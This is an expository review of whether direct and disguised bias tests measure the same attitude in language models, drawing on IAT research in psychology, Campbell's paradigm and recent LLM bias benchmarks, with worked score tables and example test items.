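# Do direct and disguised bias questions measure the same thing in language models?

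## What a bias score is meant to show

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and follow written instructions. The text contains stereotypes, so researchers test the models for bias, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks ask directly whether the model agrees with a stereotype. Others disguise the question by setting a task, such as matching words or choosing between two people, in which a stereotype can affect the answer even though the instructions never mention one. Scores from the two kinds of benchmark often disagree, and it is not obvious whether this is because they measure different things or because they measure the same thing poorly.

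OpenAI's GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement "women are bad at managing people", according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The same researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. When asked who should lead which, GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern persists in newer models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports stereotyped word matching in several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

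The two questions are scored on different scales. For the statement, the score is how often the model agrees, so a model free of the stereotype scores zero. For the workshop task, it is the share of runs in which the woman gets the wedding workshop, and an unbiased model scores one half. The questions also differ in content, not only in how openly they test for bias. The statement asks the model to judge a claim about women in general, while the workshop task asks it to compare two named people. A model could reject the general claim every time and still, with little other information, pair the names and jobs as they are most often paired in its training text.

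### Constructs, reliability and validity

Prejudice against a group, like intelligence or shyness, is a construct, meaning a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They can observe answers to items, the individual questions or tasks that make up a test. Researchers can then use a statistical model to infer a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that would account for the pattern of answers across many items. They cannot tell from the statistics alone whether that quantity is prejudice or something else.

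A direct item, such as the statement about women managers, is an open request for a view about a group. A disguised item, also called an indirect item, draws out a response to the same content without being openly presented as a question about bias, as in the workshop task.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is consistent rather than noise. If an observed score X is the sum of a consistent part T and an error E unrelated to T, the reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), a number between 0 and 1. Psychologists mainly estimate it from how strongly the items in one sitting correlate with each other (internal consistency) and from how consistent scores are when the same people take the test again (test–retest reliability).

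Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, suppose ten models take a questionnaire in which every item states a stereotype, and some of them agree with nearly any statement while others agree with nearly none. The models that agree with nearly anything will score as more prejudiced each time they take it, so reliability will be close to 1 even though the ranking has nothing to do with prejudice.

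A construct can't be observed directly, so a test's validity has to be shown indirectly. The standard approach goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of theoretical predictions, some of them about observable things. Greenwald and Lai (2020) explain in *Implicit Social Cognition* that, in practice, the evidence consists of correlations with measures of other things that should be related according to the theory. Two tests of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with tests of something different (discriminant validity).

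Evidence of this kind is patchy in research on language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review in the proceedings of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts with many possible definitions or no clear one. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, a generous count because it includes those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena, the comparison that matters most for direct and disguised tests, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of every sort, from reasoning to code generation,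 not only bias, but there is little reason to expect bias to be easier to define.

### Why psychologists disguised the question

Disguised questions about prejudice come from psychology. People asked directly whether they prefer one race to another may adjust their answers to make a better impression. This concern is specific to sensitive topics. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 122 research reports and found that self-reports predicted behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions rather well on average, with a correlation of 0.36 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation). Self-reports were less predictive on socially sensitive topics, which are the topics bias tests cover.

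The best-known disguised measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. In a version about age, participants use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as possible, without being asked what they think of old people. In one block of trials, young faces share a key with good words, and elderly faces share the other with bad words. In another block, young faces share a key with bad words, and elderly faces with good words. The score is based on the difference in speed between the two blocks. Participants who sort faster in the first block are assumed to associate youth with good, and age with bad, more strongly than the reverse.

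The IAT and the questionnaire give different results for the same population. Greenwald and Lai cite data from 732,881 people who took a race IAT online and also reported their preference. The average preference for White over Black was 0.31 standard deviations by self-report and 0.86 by the IAT. On three political topics in the same body of data, however, self-reports were further from neutral than IAT scores, so a disguised measure does not always show a stronger preference.

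### What the human evidence supports

The averages could differ because people understate a single attitude when asked. The correlation is better evidence, because if both tests measured one attitude, people who score high on one should score high on the other. In *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test*, Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) found a mean correlation of 0.24 between IAT scores and self-reports across 126 studies. Greenwald and Lai list five large analyses of the IAT, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.36. Noise partly explains why these correlations are low. Greenwald and Lai put the IAT's internal consistency at 0.80 but its test–retest reliability at only 0.50. If the questionnaire has a reliability of, say, 0.80, correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.24 to 0.24/√(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.38, which is still modest for two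 measures of supposedly the same thing.

The correlations also vary widely around the average. *What moderates implicit explicit consistency* reports a correlation of 0.86 between an IAT and self-reported attitudes in the 2000 US presidential election. It also cites a 1995 experiment in which a different disguised measure, evaluative priming, was unrelated to a standard questionnaire on racism. Evaluative priming measures how seeing a face speeds or slows people's sorting of a word as pleasant or unpleasant. People have more reason to hide racism than to hide whom they vote for, so the contrast fits the idea that people shade their answers. It could also arise because people have firmer opinions about candidates.

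Hofmann and colleagues list five reasons why self-reports and disguised tests might correlate weakly. People may distort their self-reports, or lack introspective access to what the disguised test measures. The question may lead them to retrieve different information from memory. The two methods may differ in ways that have nothing to do with attitudes. Finally, the constructs may be independent. Hofmann and colleagues found higher correlations where self-reports were more spontaneous and where the two measures matched more closely in concept, which is evidence against complete independence. We can't tell from a low correlation alone which of the other four reasons apply.

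Critics doubt that the IAT measures a distinct kind of attitude at all. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, a critique from 2021, makes the case with correlations from data that Vianello and Bar-Anan collected on three topics:

| Topic | Self-report and IAT | Self-report and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
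| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

If the IAT and evaluative priming both measured an implicit attitude separate from the explicit one, they should correlate more with each other than with self-reports. But on all three topics, the IAT correlates more with self-report than with priming. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* concludes that convergent validity is moderate at best and that there is no evidence of discriminant validity. The argument is good, but the figures overstate it somewhat because priming is a noisy measure, and noise lowers its correlations with every other measure. Greenwald and Lai's review gives priming an internal consistency of 0.53 and a test–retest reliability of 0.26. These data therefore fail to show a separate implicit attitude, but they don't rule one out.

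A second dispute is about whose attitude the test would be measuring. Apsel and Jones describe a view that has gained ground over the past decade, that IAT scores reflect patterns people pick up from their surroundings, such as which groups and traits occur together, rather than private prejudice. In its favour, simple statistical models of word co-occurrence, trained on ordinary text, reproduce associations that resemble human IAT results. Greenwald and Lai counter with a survey of 95 topics and more than 100,000 participants, in which people's own stated attitudes predicted their IAT scores better than their estimates of what others or their culture thought did. But even the researchers who ran that survey concluded that people form the associations through experience of a culture, so the two views may be closer than they seem. Personal attitudes are even harder to distinguish from absorbed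 patterns in a language model, because nearly everything it has absorbed is text.

Studies of behaviour could have settled the matter but have not. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. IAT scores were weakly related to behaviour towards social groups, and the relation varied so widely that they expected most correlations to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. Much of this variation came from study design. The average correlation was 0.37 in studies that scored high on a set of design features, such as a close match between test and behaviour and a behaviour that involved both groups, and 0.02 in studies that scored low. The IAT and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not, even after a correction for noise, which suggests that they are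 not interchangeable. The correction is shaky, because only 20% of the reliabilities it needed for the IAT and 33% of those for self-reports were available, and Kurdi and colleagues had to fill in the rest statistically.

### Direct or indirect, explicit or implicit

Some of the confusion over these results comes from conflating two distinctions. "Direct" and "indirect" describe tasks. Greenwald and Lai, taking their definition from research on perception, call a measure direct if the instructions tell the respondent to make the judgement that the researcher scores, and indirect if they do not. A measure can therefore be classified from its instructions alone, whether or not the respondent sees through the disguise. "Explicit" and "implicit", in the psychological sense, describe mental processes, which can't be identified from the instructions. An explicit process is deliberate and open to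 introspection, while an implicit one is automatic and perhaps unconscious.

The IAT measures associations indirectly, but people can be partly aware of those associations. In a 2014 experiment that Greenwald and Lai describe, participants predicted their results on five IATs before taking them, accurately enough for the researchers to conclude that people have some conscious access to the associations. Greenwald and Lai therefore define "implicit" only as "indirectly measured", and Kurdi and colleagues likewise use the term for measures, not mental systems.

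Work on language models is less careful. Lin and Li's (2025) survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, describes implicit bias in models as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic", and then treats word matching, story writing and decisions as ways of detecting it. None of those tasks can show that a process in a model is unconscious. Bai and colleagues also use the word "implicit", but they add that indirect measurement implies nothing about conscious states, and they warn against comparing their scores with human IAT scores. The IAT times reactions, whereas their word association test gives the model a list of words such as "office" and "wedding" and has it write a name, Julia or Ben, after each one. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model gave every word the stereotypical name.

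Apsel and Jones's results show why "indirect" and "implicit" should be separate labels, although this was not the purpose of their study. They ran the word association test on models with and without reasoning, a mode in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. The task was equally indirect in both conditions, but changing how the model arrived at its answer removed most of the measured bias in one of these three models. Calling the score "implicit bias" because the task is indirect would hide this effect. It is safer to call the task "indirect" and keep "implicit" for claims about a process.

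### What an attitude could be in a language model

Greenwald and Lai define an attitude as an association of positive or negative value with an object (a person, thing or idea). They wrote that definition for people, and Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, ask whether a construct means the same thing in a model as in a human. This is a basic form of the problem of measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the latent trait in the same way across groups or formats. One can still speak of a model's attitude in at least three senses without assuming a mind.

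An attitude can be a stable tendency to respond to a group in a certain way across wordings, tasks and occasions. Such a tendency can exist even when it isn't being displayed, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ye and colleagues use "construct" in much the same way for models, to mean systematic patterns of response, and they explicitly make no claim about a psychological state behind those patterns. Models' answers shift with the prompt, the context and the settings that control how they pick the next word, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to assume a stable trait.

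In a more modest sense, a bias score is a statistical summary of many answers, as an average temperature is of many readings. Such a summary always exists. Two benchmarks will give two summaries, and no fact about the model makes either of them wrong. But a summary of answers to direct questions does not, by itself, justify any prediction about answers to disguised ones.

The strongest claim is that an attitude is a pattern in the network's internal activity that causes the biased answers. If one such pattern produced both the verdict on women managers and the choice of Ben, the answers in the two formats would share a cause, even if their scores differed. Answers alone cannot establish this, since different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Bai and colleagues looked beyond the answers by comparing GPT-4's word association scores with associations in embeddings, the lists of numbers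 that models use to represent words. The correlation was 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. But they could not access GPT-4's own embeddings and used separate OpenAI embedding models instead, so the result reveals little about what causes GPT-4's answers. In a version of Llama 3, whose internals can be inspected, the two measures agreed in the aggregate but not prompt by prompt.

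## Deciding what would count as the same attitude

Models do well on established bias tests and badly on disguised ones, which needs explaining whichever sense of "attitude" one prefers. Bai and colleagues first ran GPT-4 through three existing benchmarks and found almost no bias. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA, includes questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98% of these questions. Another benchmark poses 70 yes-or-no decisions about individuals, and GPT-4 said yes for 89.2% of White people and 90.8% of Black people when the prompt stated their race.

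Neither benchmark includes questions about the model's opinion of a group, so their items are not quite direct. Bai and colleagues then built two disguised tests around 21 stereotypes but did not present those stereotypes to the models as open statements. Their study therefore shows a gap between old and new benchmarks more than between two formats of the same item.

### Two disguised tests

In the word association test, where the model gives each word one of two names, half the words fit the stereotype of group a and half fit that of group b. The score is

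bias = N(a, A)/N(a) + N(b, B)/N(b) − 1

where N(a) is the number of words that the model pairs with group a, N(a, A) is how many of those fit a's stereotype, and N(b) and N(b, B) are the same counts for group b. GPT-4, for instance, split 14 school subjects evenly between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven were in the arts and humanities and five of the boy's seven were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With "white" and "black" in place of names, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it gave all eight pleasant words to white and all eight unpleasant ones to black, which is the maximum score of 1.

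The decision test puts similar content into a small scenario, like the one with the two workshops. In another scenario, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The score is the share of answers that give the marginalised group the worse option, and 0.5 is neutral.

Bai and colleagues gave both tests to eight models in the spring of 2024: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Meta's Llama. The stereotypes concerned race, gender, religion and health. With the original wording, the average score was 0.24 for word association and 0.65 for decisions, both well beyond what chance would produce. Bai and colleagues count bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test, but their tables for the original wording alone mark it on 15 for word association and 16 for decisions.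 The models refused to make about a fifth of the decisions.

The two tests rank the models differently from most to least biased. In Bai and colleagues' supplementary tables, Claude 3 Opus ranks first of the eight models on word association and sixth on decisions, while the smallest Llama 2 model ranks last on word association and second on decisions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, works out at only 0.19. Noise accounts for some of this difference. Two wordings of the word association test rank the models almost identically (0.98), but two wordings of the decision test correlate at 0.43. Some models also refused certain topics altogether, so the models' averages cover different stereotypes.

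The tests also give different results for stereotypes. Names typical of Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab people produced no stereotyped word associations on average, with scores from −0.11 to −0.02. Yet decisions about people with such names were among the most biased, with scores from 0.72 to 0.78. One reason may be that the word test paired the names with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the decision test paired them with high- and low-status jobs. Disguised tests should therefore be compared with direct questions separately, rather than as a single format.

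Within GPT-4 the two tests were more closely linked. Bai and colleagues put both tests in one prompt and found that the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the word association score. But GPT-4 wrote out its word pairs just before making the decision, and because it works by continuing text, it may have carried on the pattern it had started.

Comparing two people also seems to affect how much bias appears, independently of any disguise. When GPT-4 wrote one profile and answered yes or no, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller difference than in the two-person version. Some bias remained, as it agreed to give marginalised people the unfavourable option 85% of the time, compared with 59% for others.

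### The same stereotypes in both formats

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, come closer to a like-for-like comparison because they build the direct and disguised items from the same template. In the disguised version, the model fills the blanks in a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad" from a shuffled list of names, five from each group. The score is the share of runs in which both choices match the stereotype. In the direct version, the sentence names the groups in the stereotyped order, and the model rates it on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only the two agreeing answers count as biased.

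Six chat models went through 200 runs per format on each of six topics: age, disability, race, and three stereotypes about gender and work or study. Averaging over the topics gives these scores:

| Model | Direct | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.60 |
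| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The gap is large for every model, but even an unbiased model would score above zero on the disguised questions. It would score 0.28 if it picked two of the ten names at random, and 0.5 if it always picked one name from each group in random order. On race, the six models scored between 0.27 and 0.46, which is no clear sign of a stereotype. This is consistent with the near-zero word associations that Bai and colleagues found for Black names. On gender and occupation, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, which makes the bias hard to dispute.

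Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama base models, which have not yet been trained to answer users. These ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. As models and their training data grew, direct bias fell and disguised bias rose. At 405 billion parameters, the direct score was 0.03 and the disguised score was about 0.72. Further training on human preferences for harmless answers lowered the direct scores of two small Llama models, in one case almost to zero, but left their disguised scores roughly unchanged.

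The results are less clear-cut than this suggests. The chat version of the 405-billion-parameter model has a direct score of 0.21, seven times that of the base version, even though developers train chat versions to avoid offensive answers. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so their ratings may not measure anything well.

An earlier study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., *Nature*, 2024), found a similar split. The researchers gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the speakers were like. Newer models described African Americans favourably when the question named them, but attached strongly negative traits to speakers of the dialect. There too, larger models showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice.

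### Why a gap in averages is not enough

Psychologists have argued over a gap like this since 1934, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere described his travels through the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of more than 200 hotels and restaurants gave them less than courteous service. But when he asked the same establishments in writing whether they would take Chinese guests, nearly all those that replied said no. The direct question revealed more prejudice than the behaviour did, the opposite of what happens with language models.

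Many psychologists took the study to show that attitudes do not guide action. Schwarz (2007) recounts that by 1969 a review of the evidence had found the explanatory power of attitudes unimpressive. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that those psychologists misread LaPiere. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and warned that a questionnaire may fail to measure it.

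The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that there might be no inconsistency to explain. Turning away a polite couple at the desk is harder than refusing a guest by letter, so it takes more prejudice. An innkeeper with moderate prejudice will refuse by letter but accept the couple in person, much as a pupil of moderate ability passes an easy test and fails a hard one. Campbell called this pattern pseudo-inconsistency. An innkeeper would be truly inconsistent if they accepted guests by letter and refused them in person.

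Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010) brought the argument back in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*. They describe behaviour as depending on the strength of a person's attitude and the difficulty of the particular act, and they count answering a question as an act. On this view, the attitude is the disposition that all of a person's acts, verbal or not, express to some degree, rather than a hidden cause behind them. Campbell's own version required a strict order, in which anyone who performs a difficult act also performs every easier one. Kaiser and Wilson (2019) explain in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* that this leaves no room for error, so the 2010 version predicts only how probable each act is.

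For language models, openly agreeing with a stereotype would be the harder act and making a stereotyped word pairing the easier one. Developers have trained models to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and that training can deter open agreement the way fear of embarrassment does in people. A moderately biased model would then reject the statement about women managers but still give Ben the management workshop, and the same attitude would explain both responses.

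Suppose three models answer a set of direct items and a set of disguised ones. The table gives the percentage of biased answers in two invented cases, which differ only in the disguised scores.

| Model | Direct items | Disguised items, order kept | Disguised items, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| B | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 27% | 73% | 27% |

In both cases the average is about 15% for direct items and 50% for disguised ones, so a study that reported only averages could not tell them apart. When the models keep the same order on both kinds of item, a single attitude can explain the scores. C is the most prejudiced model, A is the least, and disguise makes a biased answer more likely for all three. The scores fit a simple pattern in which disguise multiplies each model's odds of a biased answer by roughly seven.

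The size of each model's gap also doesn't measure its hidden prejudice. The gaps are 22, 38 and 46 percentage points. C's gap is about twice A's, but disguising the questions has the same effect on the odds for both models. A's gap is smaller because A starts close to zero.

When the order is reversed, the model that looks least biased on direct items looks most biased on disguised ones. No single level of prejudice can then account for A and C, assuming that more prejudice means more biased answers in each format. A single property could still explain the reversal. Model size could, for example, if larger models had learned both to reject open stereotypes and to reproduce subtle ones. But such a property would not be prejudice, because more of it would mean less bias in one format and more in the other.

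Zhao and colleagues' results show signs of both patterns. Among the six chat models, the rank correlation between direct and disguised scores is 0.6, so the order is partly kept. With only six models, however, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in eight. Among the base models, the two scores move in opposite directions as model size increases, which suggests a reversal. The pattern a researcher finds may therefore depend on which models are compared.

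Campbell's argument predicts that respondents will rank in the same order in both formats only if expressing prejudice openly is about equally difficult for all of them. That is plausible for innkeepers in one country in the 1930s, but less plausible for models, since each developer decides how hard to train against open prejudice. A heavily trained model with strong biases could score lower on direct items than a lightly trained model with weak ones. The reversed order would then show that direct scores mostly reflect training, and each model could still have a single underlying bias.

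### Four claims about sameness

The claim that the formats measure the same attitude can mean at least four things. Each meaning listed below includes the ones before it and needs more evidence than they do.

1. The formats put models in the same order. The evidence is a rank correlation between direct and disguised scores across a good number of models. Researchers have to judge it against the reliability of each format.
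2. One shared trait produces that order. A general readiness to go along with any request could also make the same models score high in both formats. To rule this out, researchers need several items per format and evidence that a single trait explains the answers as well as two separate traits would. They also need evidence of discriminant validity, for instance against a measure of agreeableness on neutral topics.
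3. The items work in the same way in both formats. Disguise may make biased answers more common, but it does so equally for every item, and each item separates more prejudiced models from less prejudiced ones as well as before. This is measurement invariance across formats, and researchers can test it only item by item.
4. The averages are equal. A model with a given level of prejudice gives as many biased answers to direct items as to disguised ones. The comparison makes sense only if both formats have the same neutral point, which rating a statement and choosing between two names do not.

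A gap between the average scores on direct and disguised items is evidence only against the claim that the averages are equal. The invented case in which the models keep their order is compatible with every other claim on the list, while the case in which the order reverses fails the first one. Equal averages alone prove little. If three models scored 5%, 12% and 27% on direct items and 27%, 12% and 5% on disguised ones, the averages would match exactly, but two of the three models would still score very differently in the two formats.

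How closely the two formats must agree depends on how the results will be used. A company that wants the least biased of several models needs only for both formats to rank the models in the same order, and could then use whichever is cheaper. Someone who wants to know which stereotypes are strongest needs the items to work alike in both formats. A regulator that sets a maximum score and lets developers choose the format needs both formats to give the same average score.

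Zhao and colleagues' scores provide limited evidence about items, because they only allow a comparison of whole topics. Averaged over the six chat models, the topics fall in nearly the same order in both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Gender and occupation comes first in both, then gender and career, then disability, and race comes last. This is compatible with a disguise that affects all topics alike, but equally compatible with two separate traits that both follow how common or how acceptable a stereotype is in the training text. Agreement on the order of topics also doesn't establish agreement on the order of models, which was much weaker.

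### Four readings of the gap

The most familiar interpretation is that disguised questions reveal an attitude the model otherwise hides. Bai and colleagues lean this way when they compare models to people who endorse equality and still discriminate. On this view, training teaches a model which statements to avoid but leaves the underlying associations intact. Zhao and colleagues' small Llama models behaved as this interpretation predicts, losing direct bias while keeping disguised bias. The interpretation also makes practical sense, because few users ask a chatbot whether women can manage people, while many ask it to help assign work. It does not easily explain why Bai and colleagues' two disguised tests agree poorly. If both tests uncovered the same hidden attitude, they should rank the models more similarly, although noise in the decision test may have lowered the agreement.

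Alternatively, the formats may measure different constructs. A person can know a stereotype, and complete a phrase with it, without believing it. Similarly, rating a statement may measure which claims a model endorses, while pairing words may measure which words it has learned to connect. Neither score would then be more accurate than the other. Bai and colleagues do not want a model with no associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

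Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, give some support to this reading. They point out that researchers often describe a test as measuring "gender bias" when it measures something narrower, such as links between names and occupations. They also doubt that "implicit" and "explicit" bias are useful categories for models, which may have similar control over both kinds of answer. They prefer to distinguish only between direct and indirect tests.

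Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework called EcoLevels, which sorts tests by the kind of task. Association tests, such as word pairing, check for links between concepts. In task-dependent decisions, the model chooses an answer to an artificial but well-defined problem. Naturalistic tests examine output that an ordinary user might request, such as a cover letter. Of 24 gender-bias tests they classify, 12 are association tests, 5 are decisions and 7 are naturalistic. They recommend that researchers choose among these by ecological validity, meaning how closely a test resembles the task the researchers care about. The framework helps make sense of results that seem to conflict, such as models that pair surgeons with male names but give equal scores to equally good résumés from men and women.

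The framework also predicts that tests of similar content should correlate more within a level than between levels, because developers' training will affect tests at one level in similar ways. Association scores should follow real workforce figures most closely. Models should differ most on tests that training affects strongly, and bias should be weakest for prominent groups and high-stakes topics, because developers have tried hardest to remove it there. Morehouse and colleagues do not test these predictions. Bai and colleagues' figures fit the prediction about levels, since two wordings of one test agree better than word association and decisions do, but two wordings of one test would be expected to agree anyway.

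EcoLevels does not settle whether the constructs differ. Morehouse and colleagues treat name–occupation pairings and résumé scores as two tasks relevant to one construct, gender-occupation bias. They do not ask a model to agree or disagree with a stereotype in any of their 24 tests, so direct items have no obvious place in the framework.

A more radical reading is that there is no attitude beyond the answers, only behaviour tied to a format. Norbert Schwarz makes this case about people in *Attitude Research*, where he calls attitudes hypothetical constructs that researchers invented. People may form a judgement on the spot from whatever the situation brings to mind, which would explain the same data without any lasting disposition. The idea suits language models at least as well, since everything they write depends on the prompt. A word association score would then describe only the model's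 behaviour on word association tasks. But this reading has to account for regularities across tasks. If each format produced its own behaviour, there would be no particular reason for six topics to fall in almost the same order in both of Zhao and colleagues' formats.

Finally, the scores may be largely artefacts of how the tests work. Word pairing offers no neutral answer, and when the words are "Julia", "Ben", "wedding" and "office", the stereotype is almost the only basis for sorting them. A model may treat the task as a puzzle with an expected solution. Rating scales have the opposite problem, because a model that answers "neutral" to everything looks unbiased.

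Some of the scores are hard to interpret as attitudes. GPT-4's word association score for Arab and Muslim names was 0.56 in Bai and colleagues' pilot, −1 in the main run a few months later, and 0.21 with different wording. For Hispanic names it went from 0.89 to zero. OpenAI may have updated the model between the pilot and the main run, but the reworded version was tested in the same round as the main run, so an update probably doesn't explain the difference between those two. The results for the words "black" and "white" are harder to explain as artefacts, because GPT-4 scored at least 0.85 in every version of the test. The readings can therefore be right about different stereotypes, and only experiments that change the disguise while keeping the content and answer options fixed can show how far each one applies.

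## Writing direct and disguised versions of the same item

An experiment of that kind needs pairs of items that differ only in whether the question is direct or disguised. Such pairs are hard to write because disguising a question nearly always changes something else too. For example, the table puts the mild stereotype that older people are bad with smartphones into six common formats.

| Format | The item | Biased answer |
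|---|---|---|
| Agreement statement | "Older people are not comfortable using smartphones." The model picks a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". | Agreeing |
| Question with an "unknown" option | A grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app. Who was not comfortable using the phone: the grandfather, the grandson, or not enough information? | The grandfather |
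| Word association | The model writes "old" or "young" after each word in a list about using phones, such as "baffled", "expert", "slow" and "quick". | "Old" after "baffled" and "slow", "young" after the others |
| Dialogue | Three colleagues discuss a new booking app. The last to speak remarks that older people are not comfortable using smartphones. Does the model agree with that speaker? | Agreeing |
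| Cue in place of a group label | Person A has smooth skin. Person B has wrinkles. They are trying to book a taxi with an app. Who was not comfortable using the phone? | Person B |
| Open writing task | A grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi. One struggles with the phone and the other takes over. The model continues the story. | The grandfather struggles |

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, use the taxi scene with labels and with cues. The other items are illustrations built around it.

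### What changes along with the disguise

As in the example of the women managers, the agreement statement is about a whole group, while the taxi question is about only two people. The answer options also differ, because no point on the agreement scale is correct but the taxi question has a right answer, "not enough information". A model can miss that answer through careless reading as well as prejudice.

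The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which uses this format, partly controls for such errors. Each scene also comes in a version with an extra sentence that makes clear who struggled. Each question also has a counterpart, which in this scene is "Who was comfortable using the phone?" A model that names the grandfather every time gives one answer that fits the stereotype and one that goes against it, so the two cancel out.

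The taxi question is only partly disguised because it names both generations, and a model trained to be careful around group labels can react to them. The cue version also hides the group.

The word list, like the one Bai and colleagues used, has no scene and no way to decline. It also turns a claim about older people into a comparison between old and young. According to *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes*, earlier research on people found the highest correlation between direct and indirect scores when both measures were relative. A fair direct version of the word list would therefore ask whether older or younger people are more likely to be baffled by a smartphone.

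Both versions also need to vary in the same way across repeated runs. Apsel and Jones ran the word association test 50 times for each model and stereotype, each time sampling new words for the groups and reordering the rest of the list. A direct question in one fixed wording would be a poor match for this test, because its score would depend on that wording.

The dialogue keeps both the claim and the choice between agreeing and disagreeing. It disguises the item only slightly, because the claim still appears word for word, as a speaker's remark. But people often agree with a colleague out of politeness, and a model trained on their conversations may do the same without endorsing the claim. Earlier remarks can also supply evidence for the claim, such as a speaker mentioning that three older customers phoned for help that morning. A direct version without that fact gives the model less reason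 to agree.

Turning an item into an open writing task changes it the most. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this with BBQ in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*. They took the sentence that reveals the answer, replaced the two people in it with "one" and "the other", and had models continue the story. GPT-4 then read each finished story and answered the original BBQ question about it. A model can give the "unknown" answer only by writing a story that never reveals who was who, and a writer has good reason to reveal it. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model write each story twice, with the characters introduced in a different order each time. They counted the pair as neutral if neither story revealed the answer, or if the model matched "one" to whoever came first both times.

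Ten models produced neutral pairs in 54% to 69% of the English cases. Their bias scores on the stories were unrelated to their scores on BBQ's own multiple-choice questions in English, and slightly negatively related in Korean. The two formats may measure different things, but they also differ in length, answer options, freedom to invent details and the use of a second model as a reader, any of which could have weakened the relation. The models' scores on the English stories also varied little, from 0.10 to 0.18, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

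### Structural fit

Psychologists had the same difficulty when testing people. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, pointed out that questionnaires and disguised tests differ in much more than how openly they ask about attitudes. A questionnaire about race typically asks for opinions on complex statements about society, while a disguised test measures how quickly people react to faces or single words. They called the similarity between two tests' tasks "structural fit" and predicted that direct and disguised measures would correlate more strongly when their tasks were more similar.

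Their own test uses ratings instead of reaction times. Participants see a photograph of a Black or White man and then a Chinese character, each for a tenth of a second. In the indirect version, they rate how pleasant the character is and try not to let the photograph influence them. In the direct version, they rate the photograph and ignore the character. The two versions use the same pictures, timing and four-point scale, and differ only in what participants judge. In both, the score is the average rating on trials with White faces minus the average on trials with Black faces.

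In the first study, 75 students took both versions and filled in two questionnaires about race. The direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.64, almost as strongly as the two questionnaires did with each other (0.68). The questionnaires correlated at only about 0.25 with the indirect ratings, and no better with the direct ratings, which also ask openly about race. Weak correlations between questionnaires and indirect measures are familiar, and many researchers would attribute them to a separate implicit attitude, but that would not explain the weak correlation with the direct ratings. Agreement between two measures depended on whether they used the same task, and hardly at all on whether both were direct.

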